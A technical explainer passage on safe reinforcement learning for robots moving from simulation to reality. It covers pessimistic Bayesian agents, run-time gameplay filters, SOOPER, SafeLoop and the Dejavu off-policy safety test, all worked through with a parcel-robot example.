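Training guides with disturbances had uneven results. Zubia and colleagues tested each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, from half to one and a half times the original values. In the simplest task, which had one hazard and a cost limit of 5, training with a random disturbance of 0.29 lowered the cost under the worst combination from 805 to 3.2. In the hardest task, the same amount of disturbance raised the worst-case cost from 537 to 859. Only two of the 36 guides trained with random or adversarial disturbances stayed within their task's limit under every combination. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained too few guides to say which amount of disturbance works best.

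In a task with five hazards, a guide trained under random disturbances made training safe almost from the first run, even though the student's robot had been made 50 per cent heavier and its friction halved. The student also earned more reward early on than with an ordinary guide. All these tests took place in simulation, including those that represented the real world.

### The worst plausible hypothesis

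In the methods above, engineers decide how far reality might differ from the simulator, but an agent can also work this out from what it observes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many complete hypotheses about how the world works. It gives each hypothesis a probability, or weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation.

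Before acting, the agent ranks its hypotheses by weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose *lowest* expected reward under any of these hypotheses is highest:

maximise over π the minimum of V_ν(π) over all ν in M^β.

Here M^β is the set of hypotheses the agent has kept, and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π if hypothesis ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Raising β adds less likely hypotheses to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

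Suppose the parcel robot has three hypotheses about the floor beside the stairs:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of edge route | Value of wall route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Bare wood | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Polished stone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average | | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| Worst of the three | | 0 | 0.6 |

A robot that averages over the hypotheses takes the edge route, because its average value is 0.78 and the wall route is worth 0.6. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic robot has to consider all three hypotheses, because carpet and wood have a total weight of only 0.90. The edge route could be worth nothing if the floor is stone, so the robot takes the wall route. With β = 0.8, carpet and wood are enough. The robot ignores stone and takes the edge route, which is worth at least 0.8 under the other two hypotheses. Pessimism therefore protects the robot here only if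 β is high enough to keep stone in the set.

A pessimistic agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly picks one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour, according to their weights. It then calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

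In the example, suppose the robot is certain that its mentor would take the edge route, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The mentor's route looks 0.3 better if the robot picks carpet, 0.2 better if it picks wood, and worse if it picks stone. The robot therefore asks for help with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 12 per cent. If the mentor then crosses beside the stairs safely, the robot learns something about the floor without making the decision itself.

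Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem about events that have never happened before. If the set of hypotheses is suitable and β is high enough, then with probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, the agent will never be the first to cause such an event. The designer doesn't have to be able to describe the event. The mentor might still cause it, so the theorem is less reassuring if the mentor is careless.

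A pessimistic agent can avoid a disaster that nobody has described. For any hypothesis that fits the agent's experience, we can construct a copy in which all reward stops once the disaster occurs. As long as the disaster has never happened, both versions fit the evidence equally well. If the copy started with enough weight, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has to keep it in the set of hypotheses it considers, and under that hypothesis causing the disaster ends all reward.

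These results require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. If it is, we can calculate how high β has to be. It is a standard result on Bayesian updating that the weight of the true hypothesis has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its starting value w. If β is at least 1 − δw, the hypotheses the agent leaves out always have a total weight below δw, so with probability at least 1 − δ the true one is never among them. The agent's worst-case value is then never higher than the true value of its policy. If we accept a 1 per cent chance of leaving out the truth, β has to be at least 0.999 when the truth starts with a weight of 0.1, and at least 0.99999999 when it starts with a weight of one in a million.

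If the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses, the agent can be as confidently wrong as a group of simulators that all agree. Suppose the real danger is a rotten floorboard by the far wall. All three hypotheses in the table value the wall route at 0.6, so the worst case is also 0.6 and the robot rolls over the board. Cohen and Hutter address this by starting with an enormous set of hypotheses, such as every world that a computer program could describe in a certain technical sense. That makes it hard to object that the truth might be missing, but no real computer could do the calculation. They offer the agent as an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

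Their approach avoids one problem with robust optimisation. The usual version assumes that all transition probabilities are approximately known. Learning them from experience would mean visiting every state, including the disastrous ones the policy is supposed to avoid. A Bayesian agent can account for a disaster it has never seen if one of its hypotheses includes it.

### When caution keeps the agent from its task

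The reasoning that makes the agent avoid unprecedented disasters also applies to harmless new events. If β is high enough to stop the robot from causing its first fall, it may also stop the robot from making its first delivery to a new room, since the agent can just as easily imagine that the delivery would end all reward. A mentor can show the agent that a new room is safe only by going there first. Planning for every conceivable disaster is even worse. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

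In many environments the safest policy is to do nothing, but Zubia and colleagues point out that a guide that stands still, though safe in every possible world, has nothing to teach a student, so they reward their guides for covering distance. Even so, one guide that stayed safe in its own simulator across a wide range of masses and frictions was exceptionally poor at keeping a student safe under the worst conditions. They suggest that a guide that explores more and takes some risks can lead to a lower total cost, because it has more useful knowledge to pass on.

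A fixed level of pessimism is especially wasteful once the agent starts learning about the real environment. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) start with a cautious policy and relax it as real observations arrive. One neural network condenses these observations into a few numbers that describe the environment, such as how slippery it is. Another predicts the full range of safety penalties that might follow an action. A number η sets how much of that range the agent uses. With η = 0.9, it uses the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, and with η = 0, the average of all of them.

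Without extra caution, the policy's expected cost is at most d + L · ε(N), where d is the limit on expected cost, ε(N) is the expected error in the agent's description of the environment after N observations, and L is how strongly that error can affect the cost. The policy is therefore safe if its caution lowers the expected cost by at least L · ε(N). For example, if the limit is 10 and the error could add 3 at first, the agent has to be cautious enough to lower the expected cost by 3. Once more observations have cut the possible addition to 0.5, the agent only has to lower the expected cost by 0.5 and can choose faster routes.

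Han and Feng compared this method with others in two simulated tasks. In PointGoal2, a robot has to reach a series of targets while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. In the driving task, a car follows another vehicle. The policies then ran in new simulated environments that stood in for reality, with these average results:

| Method | PointGoal2 cost (limit 10) | PointGoal2 reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
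|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust training against false observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Adaptive caution | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |

Adaptive caution was the only method that stayed within both limits, and it earned more reward than SPiDR in both tasks. But the gain was modest in PointGoal2, and the driving rewards varied too much from run to run for a firm comparison. Han and Feng report that SPiDR sometimes avoided costs by stopping the robot altogether. SPiDR had met the limit in its developers' own tests on PointGoal2, which used different training algorithms and test conditions. Adaptive caution earned less reward in both tasks than plain domain randomisation, which broke the limits.

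When the researchers switched off the adaptation in PointGoal2 and used the average outcome from the start, the cost exceeded the limit at first and fell as the agent made more observations. Caution therefore matters most at the beginning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a safe value of η exists until the agent has made enough observations. The initial η and the estimates of L and of how quickly the error shrinks all come from tests in simulation, so they may not account for a hazard that the simulators leave out.

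The theory also assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the randomised simulators and stays the same after deployment. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a dry road turning icy, for future work. When the road turns icy, the agent may already have become less cautious because of what it learned about the dry road.

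## Can a robot test each action in simulation just before taking it?

Yes, walking robots have run such a test several times a second. Methods like SPiDR train the policy to be cautious before the robot is deployed. A run-time check instead starts from the robot's actual position and speed, and it can work with a policy that wasn't trained to be safe.

### The check, step by step

The check relies on a fallback policy, whose only job is to bring the robot to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still. Whenever the task policy proposes an action:

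1. The simulator starts from the robot's current state and applies the proposed action.
2. The fallback policy then takes over in the simulation for up to H steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a safe resting state without failing on the way, the real robot takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the real robot follows the fallback policy.

The robot repeats this from each new state. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, write the condition for accepting an action as

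x_τ ∈ T for some τ ≤ H, and x_s ∉ F for every s ≤ τ,

where x_s is the simulated state after s steps, T is the set of safe resting states and F is the set of failures, such as falls.

Suppose the parcel robot starts at rest and the simulator is accurate. The robot takes an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards, so the fallback works from every state the robot reaches. If the next proposed action fails this check, the robot can use the fallback to stop safely. *ISAACS* (2022), a forerunner of the gameplay filter, uses the same rule, switching to a fallback that has already passed the check.

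The simulator therefore only has to predict one action and an emergency stop, rather than the whole delivery, so errors have less time to build up. Nguyen and colleagues add that the only uncertain part of this prediction is how the outside world will behave, because the real robot would run the same fallback policy as the simulated one.

A poor fallback causes false alarms, since the check rejects any action that the fallback can't recover from. The check can also miss dangers if the fallback's supposed resting state isn't safe. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested this with a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, using three versions of a filter for 1,000 simulated episodes each. With a filter that only avoided failure, the robot rarely completed the jump. With one that also required it to reach the far side, it often got across but could still fall while landing or steadying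 itself. The third also required it to stay safe after landing, and succeeded significantly more often than either of the other two.

### How far ahead must the check look?

A violation may become unavoidable before it is visible, as with the fast car that cannot brake at the last second. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) call a state *irrecoverable* if it isn't a violation itself but every sequence of actions leads to one. They assume that the violation then follows within some fixed number of steps, H*. A perfect simulator run at least H* steps ahead can detect every irrecoverable state. For the car, H* is at most the time it takes to brake to a halt.

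Suppose the parcel robot is moving at 2 metres per second, 0.7 metres from the top step. It proposes to roll on for a tenth of a second, which would leave 0.5 metres. The fallback is to brake, and the stopping distance is

v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, μ is the friction between wheels and floor, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the simulator assumes a friction of 0.5, the robot needs 0.41 metres to stop, so it would halt 9 centimetres from the edge. The check accepts the action.

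But suppose the real friction is 0.3. The robot rolls on, and at the next check the simulator finds that rolling any further would leave too little room to stop. The robot brakes, but it needs 0.68 metres and has only 0.5, so it goes over the edge at about 1 metre per second. With the correct friction, the check would have rejected the first proposal and the robot would have stopped 2 centimetres short of the edge. The check approves that proposal only when the friction is set above about 0.41, so assuming 0.5 would lead to a wrong approval even if the real friction were 0.4.

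If the filter allows every action that passes in simulation, the robot can go up to the predicted limit, where small errors matter most. One remedy is to run the check with the lowest plausible friction, as in Pecka and colleagues' cautious simulator. On a floor with a friction of 0.5, this would make the robot stop 20 centimetres further from the stairs than necessary.

A look-ahead that is too short can miss the danger even if the simulator has the right friction. Suppose the friction is 0.3 and the check simulates a tenth of a second of rolling and three-tenths of braking. When the simulation ends, the robot is 3 centimetres from the edge and still moving at more than 1 metre per second, but it hasn't fallen, so a check that only looks for falls would accept the action. Requiring the robot to come to rest within the simulated time would rule the action out, but it would also cause a false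 alarm on the floor with a friction of 0.5, where the robot would have stopped safely a moment later.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the look-ahead in simulation. When the check required the robot to reach a stable stance, the robot never fell, even with a look-ahead of only ten steps (about a tenth of a second), though the filter intervened more often. When the check only tested for falls, a short look-ahead led to more falls than using no filter.

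### How large a penalty makes the agent stop in time?

Thomas and colleagues use a short look-ahead to train a policy rather than to check each action. In their model, an agent that commits a violation stays in that state forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. They work out how large C has to be for the best policy to avoid irrecoverable states as well as violations.

An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps before the penalty starts. A safe action can earn at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. With a discount factor of γ, the safe action is always worth more if

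C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 0.11 when violations follow within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 steps, and 151 within 500 steps. The penalty has to grow because discounting makes later violations count for less.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do. For an imperfect simulator, Thomas and colleagues let the prediction be a set of possible next states, which must always contain the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. This pessimistic value is never higher than the action's true value, and an unsafe action's true value is below r_min/(1−γ). So if at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1−γ) or more, the action the agent ranks highest is safe.

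In the braking example, predictions that cover every friction from 0.3 to 0.5 would meet the requirement, but predictions for 0.45 to 0.55 would not. But in unfamiliar states, the set of predictions may have to be so wide that no action reaches the required value, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

Thomas and colleagues tested a practical version on four simulated robots. The robots had to learn to run or walk without falling over or, in one task, without hitting their heads. The agents learned world models from experience and used them to look ten steps ahead. Their rewards were similar to or higher than those of agents without a world model, and they committed only a fraction as many violations, though they still committed some.

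The guarantee doesn't cover this version, because it averages over several learned models instead of taking the worst prediction. The researchers found that using the worst prediction was probably too cautious and discouraged exploration. They also note that looking further ahead isn't always better, because errors can compound over more steps.

### Simulating an opponent

Nguyen and colleagues built their run-time check for two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics S40 and the Unitree Go2. Describing such a robot's posture and motion takes 36 numbers, but methods that calculate the safe states systematically can handle only five or six. The researchers therefore trained two neural networks against each other in a physics simulator. One, the fallback policy, moves the legs to bring the robot into a low, stable stance. The other, an adversary, is trained to knock the robot over by pushing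 anywhere on its body with a force of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

While the real robot walks, the check simulates the proposed action and the fallback for up to three seconds, with the adversary attacking throughout. One processor core on a separate computer ran about 3.5 checks per second, and the wireless link caused most of the delay.

The adversary makes the check pessimistic because its pushes also stand in for simulator errors. Domain randomisation is weaker here because random pushes rarely combine the most damaging place, direction and timing. A fallback trained with random pushes withstood only 43 newtons in its weakest direction, while the one trained against the adversary withstood at least 100 newtons in every direction tested.

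For the main test, people tugged the S40 with a rope as it walked. The robot also crossed uneven ground with a slope and foam mounds, although training had covered only flat ground. One of the alternatives was a filter that relied on a learned risk score instead of a simulated future:

| Controller | Runs without a fall, with tugs | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
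| Walking policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| Filter with a learned risk score | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |

In the three runs where the robot fell despite the gameplay filter, the tugs peaked at 52.7 newtons or more, just above the limit used in training. The fallback was in control 17 to 19 per cent of the time. This slowed the robot on uneven ground, where successful trips averaged 41 seconds, compared with 16 for the walking policy alone.

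The gain was smaller against a good conventional controller. The Go2 stayed up in 8 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter and in 7 of 10 with its manufacturer's walking policy. Nguyen and colleagues warn against close comparisons, because nobody could repeat exactly the same tugs by hand. The samples are also small, so even ten runs without a fall are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true fall rate of up to about 26 per cent.

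In a tougher test, run in simulation, the researchers trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter, with the same limit on force. The robot stayed up in only 3 per cent of 1,000 runs, compared with 84 per cent when the pushes were random. The filter's own adversary may have been too weak to expose some dangers, or the fallback may have been unable to cope with them.

The check is therefore more reliable when it predicts a fall than when it predicts safety. If the simulated robot falls, at least one permitted push can cause that fall, provided the physics is right. If it stays up, a stronger adversary might still have knocked it over. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method should not be relied on alone in a system where a failure would be unacceptable.

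*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the approach to contests between legged robots, where the simulated adversary is the opposing robot. It trains both sides with an algorithm that converges to a local solution, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy slightly. A very different attack might still succeed.

The gameplay filter's fallback and adversary were trained entirely in simulation. The real robots supplied readings of their own posture and motion during the tests, but the filter did not learn from these readings.

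### Exploring with a safe way back

The gameplay filter's fallback doesn't improve with experience. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, which uses a similar check to let a robot learn in the real world. SOOPER starts with a cautious *prior policy* trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A second policy explores, and the prior policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

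At step t, the robot follows the exploring policy as long as

cost so far + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d,

where d is the limit on safety cost for the whole run. Q(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking action a and following the prior policy from then on, plus a charge for disagreement among learned world models. Suppose the limit is 5, the robot has already incurred a cost of 2, and we ignore discounting. If the action and the prior policy should add 1.5 and the disagreement charge is 1, the total is 4.5 and the robot goes ahead. In a less familiar place, the charge might be 2. The total would then be 5.5, and the prior policy would choose the action instead.

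Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every run, including the first. The proof assumes that reality is always among the agent's plausible models, that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the researchers know how sharply outcomes can change from one state to the next. It also assumes that, from every state, the prior policy is at least as safe as the best policy that meets the limit. This last condition is demanding, and a prior policy trained only on gentle driving might not meet it during a skid.

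The exploring policy trains inside the world model. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would hand control to the prior policy, and the agent receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned. This encourages it to find routes that don't trigger the check. It also earns a bonus for visiting situations where the models disagree, so that real data can resolve the disagreement. In simulated tests, the agent needed the prior policy less and less often. When the researchers let the runs continue past that point, the agent kept incurring high safety penalties in two tasks.

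The real-world test, like one of SPiDR's, used a remote-controlled car with tyres as obstacles. The prior policy came from a physics simulator, while the world model and the exploring policy learned from real driving. Over five repetitions, the car ended up with about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. In a second version, the prior policy learned from about ten minutes of recorded real driving (25,000 steps), and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

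A simpler fallback can also be safe but do little to help the agent learn. In a simulated navigation task, an agent that fell back on braking stayed within the safety limit but learned more slowly than one with a prior policy that could already do a similar task. Zubia and colleagues had a similar concern about guides that stand still.

Like SPiDR, SOOPER limits expected cost, so it can't guarantee that a robot will never take a catastrophic action. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about particular dangerous states for future work.

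### Returning to an earlier position

A robot arm that is handling objects often can't finish its task if it simply stops. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, give it a different fallback, which is to go back to a position that looked safe a moment earlier. The arm's ordinary controller is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. SafeLoop leaves this network unchanged and adds two components:

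- A *risk predictor* looks at the last three camera frames, the arm's position and the proposed action. It estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it would occur, both for the arm itself, such as a collision, and for objects, such as a dropped cup.
- A *decider* uses these estimates about once a second to let the arm continue, save its current position, or return to a saved one.

After the arm goes back, the vision-language-action model generates a new movement. The model's output is partly random, so the next attempt may avoid the hazard.

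SafeLoop's check is weaker than the gameplay filter's. It forecasts risk directly, without simulating the movement step by step, and treats a position as "safe" solely because the predicted risk there was low. It also doesn't test the fallback before accepting an action. The arm looks for a collision-free path back only after deciding to return, and it can't go back if there isn't one.

The researchers ran 384 simulated trials per method, spread over 24 tasks. With one vision-language-action model, π0, the results were:

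| Method | Completed the task | Arm hazards | Object hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New movement without going back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Risk predictor limited to one frame | 43.7% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Going back to an earlier position made a large difference. Lou and colleagues explain that once the arm is wedged against something, a new movement from the same position may not free it. Only stopping when the predictor detected a hazard reduced task success to almost zero. A single frame isn't enough for a good warning, because it doesn't show how fast the arm is approaching an obstacle.

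Timing also mattered, because an older failure detector called SAFE often warned about an object only after the arm had dropped it. When SAFE was combined with backtracking, its arm hazard rate was 4.4 per cent, slightly lower than SafeLoop's, but its object hazard rate was higher, at 9.9 per cent.

Lou and colleagues tested SafeLoop on real robots folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer, with 25 trials of each task. It reduced hazards by about 78 per cent on average, while task success stayed about the same. The decider had trained entirely in simulation and transferred without changes. But the risk predictor needed further training on labelled images of the real robot, so the result doesn't show that the whole system can transfer from simulation without real data.

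The reduction was large, but about a fifth of the hazards remained. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, finds that formal safety guarantees are still weak for long tasks involving physical contact. SafeLoop offers no such guarantee, and the arm may repeat the same mistake after going back. Going back restores only the arm's position, so it can't repair a broken cup.

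## Can real data make deployment safe however bad the simulator is?

Most safety guarantees so far require knowing in advance how wrong the simulator can be. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, present a method called Dejavu that doesn't require this. Dejavu uses the simulator only to propose policies, then uses a statistical test on real data to choose which to deploy. If the test's assumptions hold, Dejavu will probably keep the average safety cost below a limit however bad the simulator is, but it can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

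Dejavu needs a baseline policy that already runs safely in reality. Suppose the parcel robot has made deliveries for a year, and its engineers train a faster policy in a simulator. Dejavu uses the baseline policy's trips to estimate the new policy's average safety cost on the real landing without running the new policy there. Collecting this evidence adds no risk, because the robot would have used the baseline policy anyway. If the new policy passes the test, it becomes the baseline and the engineers can train another.

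### Estimating a policy's cost without running it

The estimate relies on *importance weighting*, which gives a recorded trip more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the baseline to make it. Suppose the baseline takes the edge route on 10 per cent of trips and the new policy would take it on 20 per cent. In 10,000 trips, the baseline took the edge route 1,000 times and fell on 10 of those trips, and it never fell on the wall route. Each edge trip gets a weight of 0.2/0.1, or 2, so the 10 falls count as 20, and the new policy would fall about twice in every thousand trips. If the limit is 1.5 falls per thousand, the baseline meets it and the new policy does not.

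This works without a simulator because the floor is equally slippery for both policies, so its effect cancels out of the ratio. Only the probabilities of the robot's own actions remain, which the engineers know exactly because they have both policies.

In a longer task, the weight at each step is the product of the ratios for all the actions up to that point. For each recorded run, Dejavu calculates

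X = the sum over all steps t < H of γ^t · min(ρ₀ρ₁…ρ_t, ρ_max) · c_t.

Here ρ_t is the new policy's probability for the action at step t divided by the baseline's, c_t is the safety cost at that step, H is the number of steps in the recording, and ρ_max is a cap on the weight. If the cap never takes effect, the average of X over many runs is the new policy's expected safety cost for those H steps. The test then adds an allowance for harm after step H.

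### An upper bound that survives repeated checks

The average cost over a limited number of runs can be too low by luck, so the test needs an upper bound on the true cost. Ordinary bounds apply when the number of runs is chosen in advance. They don't account for an engineer who checks after every batch and stops at the first good result, because each check is another chance to be misled.

Dejavu's bound comes from an imaginary bet. Divide X by its largest possible value, so that the result, Y, lies between 0 and 1. A gambler who wants to show that the true average of Y is below some number m starts with 1 unit of money. After each run, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

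1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is a stake chosen before the run. The gambler gains when Y is below m and loses when it is above. If the true average is m or higher, the bet is fair or unfavourable whatever stakes the gambler chooses. Ville proved in 1939 that the money then has a probability of at most α of *ever* reaching 1/α. If it does reach 1/α, we can conclude with confidence 1 − α that the true average is below m.

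With m = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the money has to reach 20. Dejavu limits the stake so that the worst possible run only halves the money. At the largest allowed stake, a harmless run increases the money by about 5.6 per cent, so 56 harmless runs in a row are enough. The guarantee holds whenever the engineers stop, so they can check as often as they like and stop as soon as the policy passes.

### Unlimited updates with a fixed risk

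The idea of testing a policy on another policy's data is older. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used such data in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's expected reward. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published the same year, they turned this into a way to approve new policies without a simulator. They used a fifth of the real runs to find one promising policy and kept the rest to test it, because testing many policies on the same runs would have given each a chance to pass by luck.

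The strictest of the test's three versions relies on no false assumptions. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, it approved improvements after 900 runs, or 400 when the search stayed close to the original policy. A version based on resampling the data found improvements with as few as 50 runs, but its error rate can exceed the chosen limit for some kinds of data. In practice, with the limit set at 5 per cent, all three versions wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time.

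That 5 per cent applies to each round of testing, though, and the risk grows with the number of rounds. The paper originally bounded the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds by 2δ, where δ is the level for one round. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and no longer limits the risk.

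Dejavu instead divides a fixed error budget, α, among all the tests it will ever run. The simplest division gives successive tests shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These shares add up to 1, so the total risk never exceeds α however many tests it runs. If α is 0.075, the first three tests can have error probabilities of 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625.

Dejavu reuses both data and error budget, because otherwise the tests would soon become so strict that hardly anything could pass. If it rejects a policy, it keeps the recorded runs and uses them to test the next one. If it approves a policy, it passes that test's share of the error budget to the next test. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which limits the probability of approving at least one unsafe policy. If the approved policy was safe, the test made no error and its share is still available. If the policy was unsafe, the guarantee has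 already failed, and a second failure would not change that probability. In an unbroken series of approvals, the error probability available to each test rises towards about 0.65α instead of falling to zero.

Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever running an unsafe policy, meaning one whose expected safety cost exceeds the limit, is at most α plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. In their experiments, α was 7.5 per cent and the initial policy had a 2.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, so they allowed a 10 per cent chance of running at least one unsafe policy over the system's lifetime.

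### Three deliberately wrong simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks in which the simulator was too optimistic. "Reality" was also a simulation, with different settings:

| Task | What adds 1 to the safety cost | Limit | How "reality" differed from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity: run forward quickly | Each step at more than 3.21 metres per second | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter, damping up to 20% weaker |
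| PointGoal: drive to a target | Each step in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, damping 10–35% weaker, slightly different mass, actions delayed by one step |
| IcyLake: cross a 4 × 4 grid | Each visit to an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee in all three tasks, with each experiment repeated 20 times. Twenty repetitions can't confirm a failure rate of 10 per cent or less, because even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

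Three other methods started from the same initial policies:

- *Constrained policy optimisation* learned directly in "reality". It earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the limit.
- The method from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stayed safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. Tangri and Calliess attribute this to the amount of data it needs.
- SPiDR, which charges for disagreement among simulators, also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu.

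The comparison with SPiDR is hard to interpret. SPiDR, which As and colleagues designed to work without real data from the new environment, used none in training. But Tangri and Calliess chose its level of pessimism separately for each task by trying four or five values in "reality", and they did not include these trials in the data count. Dejavu needed no such tuning, but it used almost all the real data available to it. On HalfCheetahVelocity, it averaged 9.6 million steps, or about 9,600 complete runs.

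For 100-step runs in the lake task, the published formula gives an allowance of about 37 for harm after the recording ends. With that allowance included, no policy could meet a limit of 1.4. The researchers presumably left it out because a run on the lake ends after 100 steps.

### What a better simulator saves

Even if the simulator can't affect safety, its accuracy matters, because a poor simulator produces policies that need more real data to pass the safety test, or that never pass it.

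The amount of data depends largely on the *slack*, which is how far the new policy's true safety cost lies below the limit. Tangri and Calliess prove that a test needs, on average, at least

2 ln(1/α_k) · Γ/s

runs, where α_k is the error probability for that test, s is the slack, and Γ is the difference between the largest possible value of X and the limit. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a single run's X can be as large as 272, so Γ is about 267. For the first test, α_k is about 0.019. A policy that never incurs any safety cost has a slack of 5 and needs at least 425 runs on average. If the slack is 2.5, the figure is 850. If it is 1, the figure is more than 2,100, about twice the number of new runs the researchers allowed for one test. When the weights vary a lot from run to run, the test needs still more data, and halving the slack can quadruple the number of runs.

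Suppose the cost limit is 5, and the simulator predicts a cost of 3 for a policy whose true cost is 4. The real slack is 1 instead of the predicted 2, so the minimum number of runs doubles. If the true cost is 6, the policy is unsafe and should fail however much data the engineers collect. Engineers who suspect that their simulator is optimistic can train the policy to meet a stricter limit in the simulator, which leaves more slack in reality. Tangri and Calliess used the same limit in the simulator and in reality.

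If the simulator were wrong about everything, the robot would keep its baseline policy forever, which is safe but gains nothing from the simulator. Dejavu reduces wasted testing by abandoning a test when the policy seems unlikely to pass within the remaining runs. Abandoning a test by mistake may reject a good policy, but it can't cause a bad one to be deployed.

All of this comes from theory. The paper reports how much real data each task used, but not how that amount varied with the simulator's accuracy.

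### The first policy

The guarantee applies only if the initial policy is safe. Engineers can use one that is safe by design or test the policy on its own real runs, but testing means running it before anyone has confirmed that it is safe.

In HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, Tangri and Calliess trained the initial policy in the simulator to meet a much stricter limit than the real one, 0.5 instead of 5 in the first task and 1 instead of 8 in the second. They chose these limits by testing policies under the most adverse settings that "reality" could have. The first deployment therefore depended on the simulator, a wide safety margin, and knowledge of how wrong the simulator might be. Dejavu makes later updates safer, but engineers still need another method for a new robot's first deployment.

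The test also assumes that the real environment stays the same. If somebody polishes the landing, trips recorded on the old floor no longer show how either policy would behave. Tangri and Calliess leave changing environments for future work.

A further condition is that the engineers must not use the current baseline's data or test results to train or choose the next policy. A policy adjusted to suit the recorded runs could pass because it fits those particular runs. So when Dejavu rejects a policy, the engineers can't use that result to make later policies more cautious until another policy has passed and a new set of recordings has begun.

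### When the new policy strays too far

Importance weighting works only if the new policy stays close to the baseline. Suppose the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each action in a run. After 50 steps, the run's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so one unusual run can dominate the estimate. Usually the ratio of the two probabilities is above 1 at some steps and below 1 at others, so the effects partly cancel. Dejavu penalises differences from the baseline during training, which makes large weights less common.

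The cap, ρ_max, limits the large weights that remain. Without it, a single run's X could be very large and the bet would need far more data. In the experiments the cap was about 2.7, which a run with a ratio of 1.1 at every step would reach after 11 steps.

But a cap can make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose the baseline takes the edge route once in a thousand trips, the new policy would take it every time, and half of all edge trips end in a fall. The new policy's true fall rate is then 50 per cent. Each edge trip should have a weight of 1,000, but the cap reduces it to 2.7, so the estimated fall rate is about 0.14 per cent. Because Dejavu estimates *harm* from above, a cap that lowers the estimate makes it less cautious. The tests from 2015 also limit large values, but this makes them more cautious because they estimate *reward* from below.

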